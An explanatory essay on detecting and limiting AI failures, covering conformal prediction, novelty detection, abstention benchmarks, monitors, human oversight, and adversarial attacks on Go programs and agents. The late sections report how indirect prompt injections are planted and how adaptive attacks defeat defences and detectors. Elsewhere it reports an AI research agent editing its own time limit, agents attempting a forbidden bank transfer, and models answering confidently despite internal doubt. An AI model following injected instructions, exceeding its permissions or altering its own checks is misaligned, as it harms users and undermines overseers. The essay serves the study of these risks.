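Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without trusting the model's confidence. It produces a list of possible answers instead of a single one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets out the method, which for a 90% guarantee could go like this:

1. Set aside 999 cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
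2. Score how badly the model's output fits each right answer, for example as one minus the probability the model gave it.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the 900th as the cutoff. With n cases and a permitted error rate a, the cutoff is number (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.
4. For a new case, list every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff.

The list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time even if the model is bad, though a bad model produces long lists. This is because the score of the new case's right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when it is added to the other 999 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900.

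The argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Cases drawn independently from the same distribution meet this condition.

A system can also use the lists to decide when to abstain, deferring whenever its list is empty or too long (*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025). But the guarantee holds on average across all cases, not specifically for those in which the system acts. Suppose 80% of lists contain a single answer, which is right 87.5% of the time, and the other 20% contain every possible answer. The lists include the right answer in 90% of cases, but a system that acts only on the single answers is wrong 12.5% of the time it acts.

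High-stakes uses also require a lot of data. A 99.9% guarantee takes at least 999 set-aside cases, and a guarantee of at most one error in a million takes at least 999,999. With fewer cases, the method has to list every possible answer every time.

A change in the mix of cases breaks exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains this with two groups, one of which tends to have lower scores. Suppose 90% of the set-aside cases are easy and 10% are hard, and the lists include the right answer for 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones, or 90% overall. If half the cases in use are hard, the overall rate falls to 70%, and users can't detect the drop from the lists alone.

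*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Tibshirani and colleagues, fixes this by weighting each score by the ratio of how common that kind of input is in use to how common it is in the set-aside data. In the example, each hard case gets a weight of 5 and each easy case a weight of 5/9, which restores the 90% guarantee. However, weighting reduces the effective sample size, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. By the usual formula, 1,000 cases weighted this way are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones.

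The repair rests on three assumptions. The relation between inputs and right answers must stay the same, as the term "covariate shift" implies. Someone must know the weights or estimate them well from unlabelled inputs. Every kind of input that occurs in use must have had some chance of appearing in the set-aside data, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) restates. Weighting can therefore correct for too few damp roads in the data, but not for a kind of road that could never have appeared there.

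*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) drops all three assumptions and adjusts the cutoff as results come in. With a target of 10% errors, the cutoff moves nine steps toward caution after each miss and one step back after each success. These moves balance only if one case in ten is a miss, so over a long period the error rate approaches 10% however the data change.

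This method must be told the right answer after each case, but in medicine a missed diagnosis may take years to come to light. Its guarantee is also weak at any given moment, since a useless method that lists every answer nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time would satisfy it too. After a sudden change, the system may make a run of errors before it becomes cautious enough, which may be acceptable in sales forecasting but not in driving. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm. Trial and error works only on that assumption, so the paper studies systems that can ask a supervisor before acting.

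### Learning to recognise the unfamiliar

These repairs would matter less if a detector could recognise every unfamiliar input. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable if, in every situation within a stated range, the error of a single algorithm approaches the best possible error as its data grow.

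No algorithm can do this if the range includes all situations, because some inputs can come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar source. The best way to treat such an input depends on how common the unfamiliar source is, and the training data contain no information about that.

Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for sets of candidate rules that have limited complexity, can flag any single input, and include rules that accept infinitely many inputs. For a standard type of neural network, detection in this non-overlapping case is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that condition, but there are so many possible photographs that the result offers little practical reassurance. They also find that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the familiar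 ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to detectors that only have to rank inputs by strangeness.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that detection isn't always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, but show that it is learnable when there is a gap between them. If every unfamiliar input lies at least some known distance from every familiar one, a system can accept any input closer than that to a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as its data grow. Detection is also learnable without a gap if the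 probabilities of familiar or unfamiliar inputs vary smoothly. In general, nobody can say in advance how much data will be enough, but a fixed amount suffices if the familiar inputs all lie within a region of known size.

A system can detect an unfamiliar situation only if it differs from familiar ones in something the system measures. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any test based on a single number misses some changes completely. For example, a test that measures only brightness can't detect strange pictures of normal brightness. The proof doesn't show that such changes are common.

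Detectors that adapt to recent data face another limit. Suppose that inputs begin to look stranger. This may be harmless drift, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or truly unfamiliar cases may have started to arrive. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) constructs two such worlds in which the detector's unlabelled data look exactly the same. Any detector that limits false alarms to a rate a in the first world can catch at most a share

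a / (π + a(1 − π))

of the unfamiliar cases in the second, where π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. With a 5% limit on false alarms and 10% unfamiliar inputs, it catches at most 34%. More data of the same sort can't help, because the two worlds differ only in the labels. Someone has to examine a few of the strange cases and find out what they are.

### Abstaining with a view of the test inputs

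Systems can do much better if they see the new inputs before answering, even without the right answers. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved the first general guarantee of this kind. It holds however the mix of inputs changes, even if an adversary chooses them, as long as the rule that determines the right answers stays fixed and belongs to a known set of candidate rules.

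The Rejectron algorithm first finds a rule that fits the labelled training data. It then looks for a second rule that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees on many of the new inputs. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and looks for another. It stops when no such rule disagrees with the first on more than a small share of the remaining inputs.

The proof relies on the true rule being one of the candidates and fitting the training data perfectly. If the chosen rule were wrong on many accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there and count as a rival, so Rejectron could not have stopped. Familiar inputs are rarely rejected because Rejectron never rejects a training example.

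A simple case shows why the system needs the new inputs. Suppose a drug works only within one range of doses, and every dose tested so far has failed. The working range may lie in any gap between the tested doses. Without knowing which doses doctors will ask about, a cautious system has to abstain in every gap. If it has a list of those doses, it can abstain only in gaps that contain many of them and answer "fails" everywhere else. The working range fits inside a single gap, so the system makes few errors.

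The guarantee needs a lot of data. Without any shift, the error shrinks in proportion to v/n, where n is the number of labelled examples and v measures the complexity of the candidate rules. With an arbitrary shift, the rates of error on new inputs and of needless rejection of familiar ones together shrink only in proportion to √(v/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. If we ignore constants and logarithms, keeping both rates below one in a million takes about a trillion labelled examples per unit of complexity. An operator who accepts rejecting a tenth of familiar inputs needs only about ten million per unit for the same error rate. The algorithm also needs a comparable number of unlabelled new inputs.

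There is also no fixed limit on how many unfamiliar inputs the system rejects, so if everything is new, it may reject everything. The method suits work that arrives in batches, such as a hospital's scans, where a cluster of images might reveal a new disease even if each one looks normal by itself. It is less suited to a robotaxi encountering its first flood, because the robotaxi has no batch to compare the flood with.

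*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies systems that accept or reject a whole set of new inputs at once. If the system accepts, its error on the set must be low with high probability, and it must accept if the new inputs follow the same distribution as the training data. One method compares averages, variances and more complicated statistics of the new inputs with those of the training data. It is efficient for several simple kinds of rule when the training data follow a standard pattern such as a bell curve. For some other kinds of rule, certifying performance takes far longer than ordinary learning. If no single rule fits both the old and new answers well, the guarantee weakens accordingly.

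Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that when the training data can follow any pattern, an efficient method for rejecting whole sets yields one for rejecting single cases, and vice versa, even though rejecting whole sets seems much cruder. Both tasks are then hard even for rules that just draw a straight boundary, since solving them efficiently would also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. For straight boundaries, the difficulty disappears if, before seeing the new inputs, the system can ask for the right answers to inputs it chooses. This again suggests that a few well-chosen labels help more than a large amount of passive data.

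An agent has to decide when to stop partway through a task, and its own actions affect what it sees next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this case. The system learns from recordings of an expert's actions in familiar conditions. It also gets recordings from the new conditions that don't include the expert's actions, such as dashcam videos without the steering commands. It keeps a small set of policies that fit the expert's recorded actions equally well, and acts only while all of them choose the same action.

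If serious mistakes are rare within a task, neither the size of the panel nor the number of recordings has to grow with the length of the task. Checking each step separately would multiply the recordings needed by the square of the number of steps, or by 10,000 for a task of 100 steps.

Goel and colleagues give the example of a car that learned to drive on dry roads and pulls over in a blizzard. But its developers would need recordings of experts driving in blizzards to get the theory's guarantee. The theory also covers only harm that occurs before the system stops, but much of the harm from Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut came after they stopped.

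### When detection is the same problem again

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting small adversarial changes to familiar inputs is nearly as hard as classifying the changed inputs correctly. If a detector either correctly classifies or rejects every altered version of a picture within some distance of the original, one can build a classifier that is correct for every version within half that distance. When the detector rejects a picture, the classifier searches everything within half the distance of that picture for one the detector accepts, and copies its answer. The search always succeeds because the detector accepts the original, which is within the search range. Any picture the search finds is within the full distance of the original, so the detector's answer for it is correct.

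The search may take impractically long, but it needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to be what limits robust classifiers. Tramèr therefore thinks claims of very good detectors deserve as much suspicion as claims of very good classifiers. He examined 14 published detectors. The results reported for 12 of them would imply classifiers far better than any known, and many of those detectors failed in later tests.

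The proof doesn't cover inputs far from anything familiar, such as a flooded road, where the positive results of Garov and Chaudhuri may apply. Koopman's two stop signs are a harder case because the scenes look almost the same. A car that can tell the road worker from the pedestrian already has most of the information it needs to act correctly. If it can't tell them apart, it also has no basis for abstaining.

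Detecting when not to act is easier if the detector can use evidence that the original decision didn't. A water sensor can detect a flooded road even if the car's software can't drive through one, and a proof checker can reject an invalid proof without being able to find a valid one. Having time to examine several cases together also helps, since a case that looks ordinary alone may stand out in a batch. When abstaining does little harm, the system can tolerate more false alarms, so a crude detector can be enough.

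Even a perfect novelty detector would not identify which tasks a system would fail. If 20 tasks in 1,000 are unfamiliar and the system would fail six of them, rejecting all 20 gives up only 14 that it would have done correctly. If 600 are unfamiliar and it would fail 180, rejecting them all gives up 420 and hands most of the work back to people. To avoid this, the detector has to predict which of the 600 answers would be wrong. Without an independent check, that can take as much understanding as answering correctly.

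## How well failures are detected in practice

Current AI systems give some warning of their own failures, but it is often weak and tends to come late. Separate monitors can do better where engineers know what to check. In both cases, the share of failures caught in time (d in the risk formula) depends on how often an alarm comes early enough and someone or something can then prevent the harm.

### Confidence when conditions change

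In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared the main methods of the time for estimating the uncertainty of a neural network's predictions. They trained networks on images, text and advertising data, then tested them on data that was less and less like the training data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each.

Accuracy and calibration got worse as distortion increased. Recalibrating a network on familiar held-out images worked well for other familiar images but not for strongly distorted ones. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did best under heavy distortion, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. With most methods, networks trained only on digits still gave confident answers when shown letters.

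These networks are tiny by current standards, but the researchers controlled how unfamiliar the inputs were. Such control is seldom possible with language models, so researchers usually test them on questions that nobody could answer from the information given.

### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one question, the model must work out how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without being told the dog's weight. How often the models declined to answer ranged from almost always on a set of questions with no known answer to almost never on a set of medical questions.

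Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They sometimes gave a definite answer even though their written reasoning contained doubts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't state this in their answers. Some of these failures may therefore be easier to fix than an inability to recognise that a problem can't be solved.

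In AbstentionBench, the questions closest to a distribution shift are those whose answers changed after the models' training data ended. On these questions, models that were more accurate in general tended to be worse at abstaining.

The models in AbstentionBench are now old, but newer evidence is no more reassuring. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), about 75% of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that did express doubt were wrong more often than the rest (64% compared with 40%), so doubt helped predict errors. But an operator who accepted every answer that expressed no doubt would still have accepted many wrong ones.

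Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame much of models' tendency to guess when unsure on how developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know.

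If an exam gave one point for a right answer and deducted nine for a wrong one, the average gain from guessing would be p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only when the chance of being right, p, is above 90%. This applies Chow's rule to exam scoring. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention, because adding a few special tests for made-up answers wouldn't change what developers compete on.

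"Why Language Models Hallucinate" links factual errors to the long tail of rarely mentioned facts. It predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The prediction rests on the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of facts seen only once to estimate the share never seen. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such facts, but current scoring discourages abstaining.

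### Agents that judge their own work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. The estimates averaged 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, compared with an actual success rate of 35%; 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 22%; and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 27%.

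Overconfidence alone would be easy to correct by scaling down the confidence scores. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence was too high but still useful for ranking cases. In Kaddour's experiment, even the ranking was poor. Given one success and one failure, the reviewing agents were more confident in the success only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

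Telling the reviewers to look for bugs helped somewhat. They gave at least a 70% chance of success to 45% of failed attempts, down from 72%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered confidence about equally in successful and failed attempts, so it did not help distinguish them.

Consulting models from several companies was no safeguard either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed in advance on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

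Research agents did much better, but only at the end of a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step was higher for a successful run than for a failed one about 85% of the time. Halfway through a run, none of the signals they tested did better than 60%, and when the run was 90% complete, none reached 70%.

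The likely reason is that agents keep changing direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs included at least one switch to a new line of search, so agents' early confidence often concerned a path they later abandoned. The two studies' results may differ because a research agent can often find a page that confirms its answer, while a faulty program can look fine until someone runs the right test.

A late warning is good enough for a research report, since the operator can discard the report and start again. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, starting again worked better than interrupting the agent midway. But if an agent makes payments as it works, a warning at the last step comes after the money has been sent.

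In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple separate model to judge an agent's whole run. It consistently beat strong existing methods on eight benchmarks, but because it uses the whole run, its warnings still come late.

### Stopping and asking

An agent can also fail to stop when it has all the evidence it needs to see that it should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated office and personal tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, which differs by a single detail. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pairs right, and one that chooses at random gets at most a quarter.

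The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. On average, models were right in 81% of the cases where they should act and 59% of those where they should abstain. Stronger models have come out since, but they won't necessarily be better at abstaining. Among the models tested, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at abstaining.

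Under Chow's rule, agents should be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm, but these agents were barely more cautious. Among tasks where they should have abstained, they refused 63% of those that would change something, such as by deleting a file, and 62% of those that only required a report. Three models attempted a simulated $5 million bank transfer that they should have refused, and it failed only because the account didn't hold enough money.

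Some tasks had problems that became visible only during the work. In 74% of the cases where an agent failed to abstain from such a task, it had already received evidence of the problem from a tool but continued. A better novelty detector would help little in these cases.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse agents perform when they don't ask for missing information. They removed or obscured several essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and let the agent question a simulated colleague who knew the answers. With full information, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 5% to 39%. On the programming tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

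Ordinary work is probably affected less, because Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that a lucky guess couldn't fill, and a model failed the task if it missed even one. They also found that rewarding relevant questions during training led a fairly small model to ask better questions and complete more tasks. The improvement carried over from one type of work to the other.

Each clarifying question takes up someone's time, so asking more isn't always better. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%.

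Models that control robots have a similar problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on 6,069 pictures paired with instructions. The models abstained in 41% of cases where the object in the instruction was missing, but in fewer than 3% where the instruction could have meant more than one object. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made it abstain less often.

### Monitors outside the model

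If a system can't be relied on to stop itself, a separate program called a run-time monitor can check its actions or outputs as it works and trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many techniques for monitoring AI are new, and researchers don't yet understand their limits well. Lindsey argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that monitors that read a model's internal activity are becoming more urgent, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

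Control engineers have an older and more rigorous design called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that engineers have verified. The system repeats three steps:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor calculates whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after that action.
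3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.

Suppose the simple controller only brakes. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) that can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers another 2 metres between checks. For the car to stop in time whatever the complex controller does, the simple controller has to take over when a stationary obstacle is about 42 metres ahead.

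This guarantee holds only if the car brakes as well as assumed and the monitor detects the obstacle. On ice, where the car might slow by only 1 metre per second every second, it would need 200 metres to stop, so a monitor that assumes a dry road would react far too late. If the monitor also relies on a learned system to recognise obstacles, it may miss the same unfamiliar ones that the driving software misses. Engineers could make the monitor always assume ice, but the car would then need 200 metres of clear road ahead, which would make it useless in a city.

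Simplex is harder to apply to office work because a monitor has no equation for checking whether a contract or a medical summary is still "recoverable". The closest equivalents are fixed limits on payments and permissions.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of an agent's failures, but also 5% of the tasks that are going well. The table shows what happens over 10,000 tasks.

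| Failures | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 500 | 0.18% |

The monitor's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in every row. As the agent improves, real alarms become rarer but false ones don't, so each alarm is less likely to be real. With ten failures in 10,000 tasks, a reviewer must check about 57 alarms to find one real failure. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

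The monitor may still be worth having. With it, the reviewer checks about 509 tasks instead of 10,000 and sees nine of the ten failures. If each review costs $10, finding a failure costs about $565, which is well worth it if the failure would have cost $10,000. But this assumes that the reviewer stays as careful as at the start, even though only about one alarm in 57 is a real failure.

### People as the fallback

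The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why it is doubtful that human operators will notice an automated system's failures and take over successfully. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers couldn't automate. The operator has to monitor a process that rarely goes wrong, which people do badly, and take over when it does. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the unusual conditions demand more skill than normal operation.

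Experiments support her on both attention and trust. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers several flight-simulation tasks at once, while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers were worse at noticing the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found that people with an automated aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than people without an aid did.

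The last result is a particular problem for review of exceptions, because a monitor that flags most failures may make people less likely to notice the ones it misses.

Overseeing an AI agent is harder in some ways than watching a dial, because the agent also chooses how to do the work. Being able to pause the agent doesn't help an overseer who can't tell when to do it. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that overseers need to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time.

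One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When some of its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the results could easily have missed this. Passi and Singh also think that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. Their fieldwork doesn't measure how often this happens, but Parasuraman's experiment gives reason to expect it.

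Passi and Singh want developers to make agents' work easier to inspect, and employers to give overseers enough time, training and authority to act on what they find.

### When stopping is safe

The share of failures caught in time can be written as

d = m × h

where m is the share that the monitor flags early enough and h is the share of those that the fallback then handles correctly. If the monitor flags 95% and the fallback handles 60%, d is 57%. A perfect monitor would raise it only to 60%. The remote assistant who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus was a failure of h, since the car had flagged the right case.

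The simplest fallback is to stop. A parked car can stay where it is, and a refund request can wait until Monday. In these cases h is close to 1, and even a crude monitor is useful. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so when the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected, the crew had to take over immediately.

Stopping partway through a transaction can also cause problems. Liu and colleagues asked agents to cancel a flight and rebook a seat on a later one, but the instructions turned out to contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Stopping at that point would leave a real traveller with no flight.

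Many alarms arriving together can overwhelm even a good fallback, as in the San Francisco blackout. Suppose one person can clear 20 alarms an hour. The 509 alarms in the earlier example would take about 25 hours of work, which a small team can handle in a day. If a faulty update triggers alarms on all 10,000 tasks, clearing them would take 500 hours. That backlog is tolerable if the tasks can wait, but otherwise h falls sharply when the fallback is needed most.

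Developers can sometimes create a safe place to stop by changing the order of the steps. An agent that books the new seat before cancelling the old one can stop at any point and still leave the traveller with a flight, although the traveller may have to pay for two seats for a while. This applies the Simplex idea outside physical systems, since each step goes ahead only if there is a safe way out afterwards. Reordering doesn't help with some actions, such as sending an email or giving an injection, because they have no safe way out once done, so the check has to come first.

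## Adversaries who create unfamiliar situations on purpose

Floods and power cuts occur by chance, so the risk they pose depends on how often they happen. Someone who wants a system to fail can look for a situation it handles badly and then create it as often as they like.

### Average and worst-case risk

Suppose a system fails on only one kind of input, which makes up one in a billion random cases. It has about a 1% chance of encountering that input in ten million tasks. Developers would need three billion random tests for a 95% chance of finding the flaw, but a person who already knows about it can trigger it on the first try.

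If such people supply only one task in 10,000, the failure rate rises from one in a billion to about one in 10,000, because q, the chance of an unfamiliar case, is close to 1 on the tasks they supply. They can also pick cases in which the system is likely to fail, monitors are likely to miss the failure, and the damage is large, which worsens the other factors in the risk formula. Average risk weights each situation by how often it normally occurs. Security engineers instead use worst-case risk, the harm from the most damaging input an attacker could find. The real risk usually lies between the two and depends on how many people attack and how hard the flaws are to find.

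Repairs also help less against attackers than against accidents. In Koopman's hypothetical world with 100,000 equally rare kinds of dangerous surprise, fixing 99% of them removes 99% of the accidental risk, but an attacker can still exploit any one of the remaining 1,000.

A long safe record is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand attacks. Waymo's low crash rate was measured on streets where hardly anyone was trying to make its cars crash. A bound from the rule of three has the same weakness if nobody attacked the system during the tests.

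### Superhuman Go programs

The clearest experiments use the board game Go. KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, and many professionals use it for practice and analysis. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo's neural network evaluated any position, but it had no access to the network's internal settings.

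The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, even though KataGo was playing well above the level of the best humans. It had learned to steer games towards ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo misjudges. It was not a better Go player overall, since it lost to amateurs. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness in three years of public use.

KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it was losing, often until one move before it lost the decisive group. A monitor that relied on KataGo's confidence would have detected the problem too late. Longer searches helped only partly. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more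 than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

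| Defence | Games won by earlier attackers | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 90% |
| Different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the programs searched for different lengths of time. But in each case, a defence that looked strong against earlier attackers failed against a new one. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring-shaped groups, which people can easily teach a beginner to handle, so the failure looks structural.

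The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when that version searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, since finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

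In some ways KataGo should be easy to defend, because an attacker can only make legal moves and KataGo has trained against an opponent from the start. But in the experiments, the attacker could practise against a copy of KataGo that never changed, whereas a company that notices an attack can update its system or block the attacker.

### Hidden instructions for AI agents

AI agents face a similar problem whenever they read something a stranger wrote. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions for the agent into an email, web page or document, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its user.

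David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) why prompt injection is hard to prevent. In SQL injection, an older attack on websites, an attacker's text runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably stop it because databases can keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such boundary because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is intolerable. ITPro reports that OpenAI also treats prompt injection as a long-term security problem.

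In a public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents running on 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who can keep trying would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts, if the attempts were independent.

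In practice, attack attempts are far from independent. VentureBeat describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and the cumulative success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that level after about eight. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios but not in others, so an attacker who can choose among many targets can succeed more often than the average rate. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

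### Tests that attackers have not seen

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. Most of the original reports gave attack success rates near zero, but researchers had usually tested the defences on fixed lists of known attacks, or with automated methods that weren't designed to beat the specific defence.

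Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Adapting the attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96% against one model trained to resist injections. They also tested four separate programs designed to detect attacks. Three let through over 90% of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded in 69%, while human testers collectively succeeded in all of them.

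These experiments assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They show that a determined enough attacker could break the defences, but not what resources that would take. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

How safe a model looks therefore depends heavily on who attacks it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, shows this by accident. During the tests, a filter meant to prevent misuse for hacking sent many requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the older model faced three different sets of attacks.

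| Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Fixed set from earlier competitions | 0.06% |
| Automated attacker trained on the test scenarios | 9.8% |
| Stronger version of that attacker | About 89% |

The last figure is calculated from Anthropic's totals. The fixed set used different scenarios from the other two tests, which may explain part of the gap, but the automated attackers worked on the same 40 coding scenarios. Anyone who saw only the first result would have thought the model almost immune.

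Fable 5.1 did much better. In the hardest test, it answered 2,826 requests itself and never followed the injected instructions. This is encouraging, but if the stronger attacker trained only on older models, as its predecessor did, it had no chance to find weaknesses specific to Fable 5.1. The product also uses the older model to answer some requests. When the whole product was tested with extra safeguards on, 12.8% of all attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once in 200 attempts.

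Anthropic describes this test as much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, because the attacker could practise on the exact scenarios. In a separate test of web browsing, none of 1,100 attempts across 110 scenarios succeeded with all safeguards on. Testers had developed those attacks against an older model, so the result is better evidence about reused attacks than about new ones.

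### Robustness and scale

Leading models became much better at resisting known attacks during 2026. On the fixed set, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI (2026) says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

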